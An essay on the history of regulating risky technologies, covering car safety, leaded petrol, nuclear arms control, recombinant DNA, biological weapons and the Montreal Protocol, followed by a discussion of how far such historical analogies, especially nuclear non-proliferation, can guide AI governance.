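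American road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to nearly 51,000 in 1966. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. The first standards took effect in 1968 and included requirements for seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

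The number of lives the act saved is hard to estimate because the risk per mile had been falling since at least the 1920s. The figures below come from the National Safety Council, as cited by Langlois and colleagues.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 18.2 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |

By the federal road safety agency's slightly narrower count, the rate was about 1.2 in 2024.

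The rate fell by about 3.4 per cent a year from the mid-1920s to 1957, by less than 1 per cent a year over the next decade, and by almost 5 per cent a year in the decade after the act. The 1977 rate was 14 per cent lower than it would have been if the pre-1957 trend had resumed in 1967, and 34 per cent lower than if the slower trend of the decade before the act had continued. Neither figure measures the effect of the act alone, since Congress also imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, during the oil crisis.

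### Did drivers cancel out the safety standards?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced road deaths. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and so may drive faster or less carefully. Economists call this the Peltzman effect.

Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians would die in a year without the standards, and that the standards cut an occupant's chance of dying in a given crash by a fifth. If people drive as before, 64 occupants and 20 pedestrians die. If they drive less carefully and have 19 per cent more crashes, the total goes back up to 100, with 76 occupants and 24 pedestrians. Offsetting of this kind would therefore show up in the death figures as fewer deaths among occupants and more among pedestrians.

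Peltzman thought he had found that trace. He fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, accounting for factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict the rates up to 1972. The actual total death rate was close to the prediction, but fewer occupants and more people outside cars had died than predicted.

Leon Robertson, who studied road injuries, replied in 1977 that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with pedestrians. Motorcycles were quickly becoming more popular, so deaths in that group would have risen even if car drivers had not changed their behaviour. In 1981 Robertson compared cars built before and after the standards, instead of comparing years. He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978, and he found no sign that the newer cars were killing more pedestrians. This comparison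 is better but still imperfect, because newer cars have fewer worn parts and may attract more careful drivers.

Later work supports a middle position, closer to Robertson's. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that drivers probably offset some of the benefit, but much less than all of it. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that state laws requiring seat belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government had expected, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside cars. Pedestrian deaths also fell from about 7,500 in 1975 to about 4,100 in 2009, though they have since risen above 7,000 again. The fall is hard to reconcile with complete offsetting, although people may have been walking less.

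The 1966 act also faced a simpler problem, which was that many drivers didn't use the safety equipment. In 1983 only about 14 per cent wore seat belts. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them in 1984, other states followed, and about 91 per cent of front-seat occupants now do. The federal agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 614,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Because the agency calculated how many people in real crashes would have died without a belt, its estimate doesn't account for any extra crashes caused by riskier driving.

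### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s an expert could trace a death to a burst boiler or a car crash within hours, but the harm from leaded petrol was spread thinly across the population. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned his superiors that lead dust could build up along busy roads.

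The public noticed the danger of leaded petrol only in October 1924, when five men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel, and its maker, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales the following spring. At a conference the Surgeon General called in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. This case fits the Collingridge dilemma poorly, because experts foresaw the harm while the technology was still easy to change.

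The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to examine 252 drivers, garage workers and others. It found no good reason for a ban, but warned that harm might take longer to appear and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government left most of that research to the industry. For about four decades the leading expert was Robert Kehoe, a physician whose laboratory in Cincinnati relied on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe held that everyone naturally has some lead in the body and that it is harmless below a fairly high threshold. He had found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes.

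Kehoe's reasoning had a basic weakness, because if everybody has been exposed to lead, a normal level is not necessarily natural or safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered how widespread the exposure was while using lead to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. In 1969 he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had increased more than 200-fold since about 800 BC, with the sharpest rise after 1940. The old ice gave him a baseline from before the exposure, which Kehoe's studies lacked. Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry after he began publishing this work.

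The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the first effective rules in 1973. It required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, because carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust but stop working when lead coats them. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol because lead endangered health. Ethyl challenged the health rule in court and lost in 1976. The EPA cut the amount of lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent between 1985 and 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

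As the first reductions took effect between 1976 and 1980, a national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. The fall closely followed the decline in the amount of lead that refiners used. Among children aged one to five, the average fell from 15.2 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 0.83 by 2011–16. Petrol cannot explain the whole fall, because food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder during this period and the government banned lead in household paint. But the close match in the late 1970s is strong evidence that petrol was a major source.

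Rich countries stopped using leaded petrol decades before many poor ones. When UNEP began its campaign in 2002, 117 countries still sold it. As sales of the lead additive fell, the British-based producer Octel, later called Innospec, bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. The company pleaded guilty in 2010. Algeria ended the last sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 2021, though many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

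The rules came too late for people who grew up with leaded petrol. In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate relies on reconstructed blood-lead levels for the years before surveys began.

### Are such long delays typical?

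The European Environment Agency collected similar histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The second volume includes leaded petrol. In one of the longest cases, a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. The agency found that governments often ignored credible warnings, sometimes because the experts they consulted depended on the industry.

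These volumes are good evidence that delays of half a century happen, but weak evidence of how common they are, because the agency chose most of its cases for their lessons about late action. AI Impacts' cases of restraint are similarly weak evidence of how common restraint is. A fair estimate of how often long delays happen would start with a list of warnings from one year, say 1925, including those that governments acted on at once and those that turned out to be wrong.

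In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation, and judged that only four were real ones. This suggests that governments have rarely overreacted, but it doesn't mean that the other 84 warnings were right. In some cases the scientific question was still open, and in others governments had never regulated at all.

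### Why the late rules still worked

When harm was visible, insurers and newspapers responded as well as legislators. Insurers inspected boilers because an explosion would cost them money, and newspapers reported the dead by name. The harm from leaded petrol was harder to see, and nobody could make Ethyl pay because a child did slightly worse at school. The public therefore depended on independent measurement, and there was very little of it for about forty years.

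All three rules came many years late by the standard of control theory, which limits the delay to 1.44 doubling times for an institution that corrects a problem step by step. Travel by western steamboat doubled more than five times between 1825 and 1852. But the 1852 act set a standing requirement for each boat, so it applied to any number of boats without a new decision.

Owners also replaced worn-out machines with similar ones. The average western steamboat was a little over three years old, so new construction rules reached most of the fleet quickly. Cars last longer, and if owners replace a tenth of them each year, about 65 per cent will meet a new standard after ten years. The limits on lead in petrol worked faster because they affected old cars as soon as their owners filled up. In each case the basic technology changed slowly enough that a rule written for one year's boilers or cars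 still made sense for those built ten years later.

Each country could also protect its own people without waiting for others. Lead levels in American children's blood fell even while Algeria still sold leaded petrol. By contrast, a country that gave up CFCs alone would still have lost ozone because of other countries' emissions.

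## International agreements on nuclear weapons, gene technology and ozone-destroying chemicals

A country that gives up a weapon on its own may only help its enemies, so controlling weapons, like protecting the ozone layer, requires rivals to agree. No international police force can make governments keep their agreements.

### The plan to put atomic energy under international control

The warning about a nuclear arms race came unusually early. In September 1944, before anyone had built a bomb, the American science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant argued that other countries would catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements could protect anyone from the resulting arms race.

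In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed strict international control of the raw materials for atomic bombs, according to the Department of Energy. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors might struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one, but if only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

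Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, adding a provision that countries that broke the rules would face penalties no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones first. The two sides could not agree on the order of the steps. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and stopped its own research. The United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

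*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union had started its first reactor five days before the vote, and it exploded its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

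The Baruch Plan might have failed even on softer terms, although Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto often gets the blame. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Uranium was also less scarce than American officials had hoped, and the Soviet Union soon found supplies in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

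### The test-ban and non-proliferation treaties

Later agreements required less. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and public alarm grew. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil while the Soviets offered three at most. Fallout reveals a test in the open air, so that part of the ban needed no inspectors.

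Testing continued after the treaty, but mostly underground. The United States carried out most of its 1,030 tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground. France, which did not sign, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Fallout still declined. Radioactive carbon in the air of the northern hemisphere had nearly doubled by the mid-1960s, then fell as oceans and plants absorbed it. The treaty did little to slow weapons development but made it much less harmful to other people.

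The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, is a bargain between unequal parties. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear plants. Its inspectors aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, go missing. If the plutonium is in a form that could quickly be made into a bomb, they aim to notice within a month, because a slower check might come after the bomb is built.

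Such checks work only where inspectors know to look. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country has to accept it separately.

### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, adds that Kennedy then mentioned a possible 25 during the 1970s. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

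The treaty should not get credit for the whole difference, because Kennedy was warning of a danger, not estimating what would happen without a treaty that nobody had yet written. One of his earlier warnings had also proved wrong. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes his warning that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of the presidential term in 1964. At the end of that year five did, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was four years away.

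Around thirty countries have at least explored building a nuclear bomb, but most never built one. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have sought weapons less often than non-members, but this may partly be because countries with no interest in weapons had the least reason to stay out. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that membership made a country less likely to seek the bomb. Their result is the best evidence that the treaty itself mattered, though no statistical adjustment can capture every reason a government has for joining.

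Alliances help explain why some of the countries most capable of building a bomb have not done so. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had strong industries, but American protection reduced their need for nuclear weapons, and they risked losing it if they built any. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, American officials threatened the alliance, and South Korea gave up the purchase in 1976. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that such threats work mostly by deterring governments that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme in the first place. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mainly on governments that have already decided to put up with them, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

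Cost stopped other countries from building nuclear weapons. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project, most of it on plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium. Such plants are far harder to copy than a bomb design, so inspectors and suppliers can use them as a control point. Governments owe this control point to luck rather than good policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make a nuclear explosion with simple household materials. A treaty between governments would have been almost useless in that case.

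Other kinds of luck also played a part. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as its border war and apartheid were ending. Luck may be an even bigger part of why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

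I would not divide the credit into percentages, because the causes depended on one another. For example, inspections gave allies evidence to act on, and inspectors had something to find because the plants were expensive.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Limits on the existing nuclear powers have fared worse. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Much of that fall came from dismantling old weapons. Military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, held 9,745, about 130 more than a year earlier.

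New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, after those six months had passed, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

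President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to agree because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals.

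### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists also compete, racing to publish first, but in 1974 biologists agreed to hold back from some experiments. By then they could make recombinant DNA by cutting a gene out of one organism and inserting it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

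In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, and nobody is known to have broken it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

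They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory and banned a few experiments outright. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of which no more than one cell in 100 million would survive in the wild.

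The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, which gave it control over universities but not private companies. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, added a local control in July 1976 when it halted the riskier experiments until a panel of residents had examined them. The panel heard months of testimony and then allowed the work with extra safeguards.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and several times afterwards as evidence came in. In one experiment reported in 1979, mice fed bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special approval.

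The experiments proved much safer than Berg had feared, so the pause probably prevented little harm. It's more useful as an example of acting early on weak evidence, as Parson recommends. Researchers lost some months of work but had time to learn what the risks were, and the NIH could undo its rules without an act of Congress.

Critics argue that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents, which biologists were best placed to judge. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues object that this let scientists decide which questions counted as risks. Disputes later broke out anyway over who should own altered organisms and whether to release them into fields. The organisers could defend the narrow agenda on practical grounds,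 because a four-day meeting might have settled nothing if it had tried to cover every question.

People who call for a slowdown in AI often cite Asilomar as a precedent, but its conditions were unusual. Only a small community of researchers could do recombinant DNA research, most of them relied on public grants, and nobody had yet made much money from it.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

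A treaty already covered biological weapons, one of the subjects left off the agenda at Asilomar. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans developing, making and stockpiling them, but it set up no inspections. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the United States and three others had a veto. American officials accepted these terms partly because President Nixon had already ended the US programme in 1969, so the country had little to give up.

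The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention but soon broke it. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Part of its appeal was that Soviet scientists hoped to use the new genetic methods to make germs that resisted antibiotics.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could visit the city and map where the victims had been only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the site on one particular day. By then defectors had described the Soviet biological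 weapons programme in detail, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted the military's responsibility.

The convention may still have restrained other countries, as most never built such weapons. But it did not stop the Soviet Union, the one large power that wanted them, whose officials could tell themselves that the Americans were secretly cheating too. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. That objection is hard to dismiss, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. Inspection has worked better for chemical weapons, which take up more room. Under a separate 1993 treaty, inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons by 2023, although Syria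 hid part of its stock.

### How the Montreal Protocol got stricter

The first agreement on ozone-destroying gases was weak. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. A rough calculation shows why this was not enough. Suppose emissions have long grown by 4 per cent a year and the gas lasts 100 years in the air, so that 1 per cent of it breaks down each year. The air then holds 20 times a year's emissions:

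*amount in the air = yearly emissions / (0.04 + 0.01)*

One per cent of that amount is a fifth of a year's emissions. To stop the gas building up, countries would therefore have to cut emissions by 80 per cent. If they only halved emissions, the amount in the air would keep rising until it reached two and a half times its starting level.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol expected to revise it, so they made its deadlines easy to tighten. Members can bring forward the deadlines for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the change binds every member without new ratifications. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

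Two further measures brought in countries that might have stayed out. The first barred members from trading in the controlled gases with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country gains 5 units a year by staying outside and loses 1 unit for every ten members it can no longer trade with freely. It is better off outside when there are 30 members, but better off joining when there are 60. The second measure was the Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, which pays the extra costs of switching in poorer countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had promised the money. In November 2026 members approved another $695 million for the fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Every country has now ratified the protocol.

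Some economists doubt that the Montreal Protocol changed much at first. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs by more than it required, which suggests that they were acting in their own interest. American officials had estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had done so. This argument works well for rich countries in the late 1980s, but it does less to explain why poorer countries gave up the gases or why members kept tightening the rules.

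It helped that a small number of companies made the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and that several of them could expect to sell the replacements. Some users, such as electronics firms that learned to clean circuit boards with water, needed no replacement gas. Many refrigerators and air conditioners came to use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members amended the protocol to cut HFCs as well. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

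### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

The amount of CFC-11 in the air, a gas once common in insulating foam, should have fallen steadily after 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012 and that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks could not easily explain the increase, and the team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

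Investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam factories that admitted using CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind models, to trace around half of the increase in world emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections. By 2019 world emissions had fallen from about 70,000 tonnes a year to about 52,000, close to their level before the rise. The violation lasted for years, but it ended without a new treaty or any formal penalty.

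Factories can still legally use controlled ozone-destroying gases as feedstocks, or ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the resulting emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 international assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that feedstocks and space debris could together delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. In November 2026 NOAA still expected recovery later this century.

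The size of the ozone hole also depends on the weather. The 2026 hole was large, but the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how ozone had changed at different heights and in different months, rather than relying on the hole's size. Falling chlorine should produce a particular pattern of recovery, and the measurements matched it too well for the weather to be a likely explanation.

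### Which features carried the weight

| | Nuclear non-proliferation | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Ozone-destroying gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, because the plants are costly | At first | No, since many laboratories could make them | Yes |
| Substitutes | An ally's protection, for some | Weakened bacteria | Other weapons | Other gases and methods |
| Detectable violations | At known sites | Mostly, through published work | Rarely | Yes, in the air |
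| Rules that could tighten without a new treaty | In part | Yes | No | Yes, for listed gases |

The Montreal Protocol had all four features, so we can't tell from its success how much each one contributed, though the other cases help a little. The biological weapons treaty covered much the same governments in much the same years, and the clearest difference is that outsiders could not see what a sealed laboratory was doing. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so emissions from a factory can be detected in the air even if its records are hidden.

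Substitutes made governments and companies more willing to agree, but did not guarantee that they would. Britain and France, for example, built their own nuclear bombs even though they had American protection.

Adjustable rules mattered because the first version of an agreement is usually too weak. They also change what happens when governments disagree. New START's limits expired when the United States and Russia failed to replace them, but the Montreal Protocol's cuts have no expiry date, so the latest deadlines would stay in force during a dispute between members.

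Detection, however, needs continued funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. Scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China using stations downwind of the factories, but they had no station close enough to find the source of much of the remaining increase.

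## How much historical comparison can prove

The ozone treaty, the American steamboat act of 1852 and Arizona's cotton refuges all seem to have worked. In each case, the authorities could control something that their target needed or could not avoid. These cases cannot show that slow institutions usually succeed when they have such a control point, because they were not chosen at random from all the attempts to steer a technology.

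### Missing cases and unseen alternatives

Writers tend to choose cases that people already talk about. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He says he chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. But fame is a poor guide to what happened. The well-known Ottoman ban on printing, for example, may never have existed.

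Suppose governments make 100 attempts to steer a technology and 20 succeed. If historians write about three quarters of the successes but only an eighth of the failures, their books will describe 15 successes and 10 failures, and the success rate will seem to be 60 per cent instead of 20. If they favoured failures to the same degree, as a collection of cautionary tales might, it would seem to be 4 per cent.

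Studying only successes also makes it hard to tell what caused them. Suppose 15 of 20 successful institutions had a control point, and so did 60 of 80 unsuccessful ones. The share is 75% in both groups, but someone who looked only at the successes could conclude that control points matter. Kelly's list of bans that ended and AI Impacts' collection of successful restraint each leave out cases needed to compare the two groups.

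People often decide what counts as success only after they know the result. The 1963 test-ban treaty succeeded if its aim was to reduce fallout, but largely failed if its aim was to slow weapons development. Vermeer defines a failure of governance as an outcome "broadly considered to be adverse" that results from a breach of existing controls. This definition depends on later opinion and leaves out harms that nobody had tried to control. For example, Americans burned leaded petrol for decades with almost no national rules to breach.

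It is also uncertain what would have happened otherwise. Even for the ozone layer, where scientists could model a world without the treaty, they disagreed about how long governments would have let the damage grow. Speeds are also hard to compare because historians measure steamboat travel in miles, chemists measure CFCs in tonnes and biologists count generations of moths. Converting these to doubling times helps only if the quantity that doubles is closely related to the harm.

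The worst failures may leave nobody to record them. Suppose the chance of a war that killed everyone had been 1 per cent each year since 1945. Humanity would have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026, and any historians alive then would look back on 81 years without such a war, just as they would if the yearly risk had been one in a million. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the anthropic shadow. Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of low risk, because survival is more likely when the risk is low. Near misses such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 are useful evidence on either view, since people live to report them.

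### How to test an analogy

One historical case might still be a good guide to another, even if there is no general law. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of an analogy that offers very weak support. Reid had no reason to think that these similarities were what made life possible on Earth.

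An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected, in the case we already understand, to the feature we want to infer. The two cases must also have no known difference in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once explained heat by analogy with a flowing fluid, but Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

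Her conditions are too strict for some purposes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. In 2010 Paul Bartha proposed a more flexible version that also allows the connection in the source case to be a correlation or a mathematical proof. The analogy fails only if the target lacks something that this connection depends on.

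An analogy used for policy has to rest on a causal connection, because a government wants its rule to have an effect. The test is whether the new case shares the feature that produced the result in the earlier one. Cotton refuges work partly because resistant moths mate with susceptible ones. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so a refuge could not dilute their resistance in this way. It might still help in another way, if resistant bacteria grow more slowly than others when there is no drug.

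The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because he thinks the quality of an analogy depends entirely on the facts of the case. The test is compatible with his objection because it is only a guide to which facts to look for.

### Are nuclear weapons a good guide to AI?

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI. Maas observes that comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to rivalry between states, while comparing it to electricity draws attention to its many uses across the economy. He recommends asking what each comparison hides. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them propose an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or controls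 on AI chips modelled on controls on uranium.

It is more useful to ask whether inspecting sites and controlling a scarce material could limit who has dangerous AI, as they helped to limit who has nuclear weapons, than to ask whether AI is like nuclear weapons. The second question is too vague to test. Nuclear control was possible because nobody can build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and costly plants can make.

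| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Uranium or plutonium, in amounts set by physics | Chips, in amounts that fall as methods improve |
| Visibility | Plants give off telltale particles | Data centres are large, but their work is hidden |
| Number of actors | Nine states | Few can train the best models, many can run released ones |
| Civilian value | Largely separate from the bomb | Often in the same model as the danger |
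| Ease of copying | A design is useless without the material | A copied model works on suitable chips |
| Speed of change | Old bombs still matter | Methods can change within months |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It reports a correlation of over 95 per cent between the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's performance on standard tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly compares training a model to enriching uranium. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because fewer suppliers make advanced chips than produce uranium, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

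Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that this advantage will last. One Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, but smugglers have reportedly taken many chips to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own.

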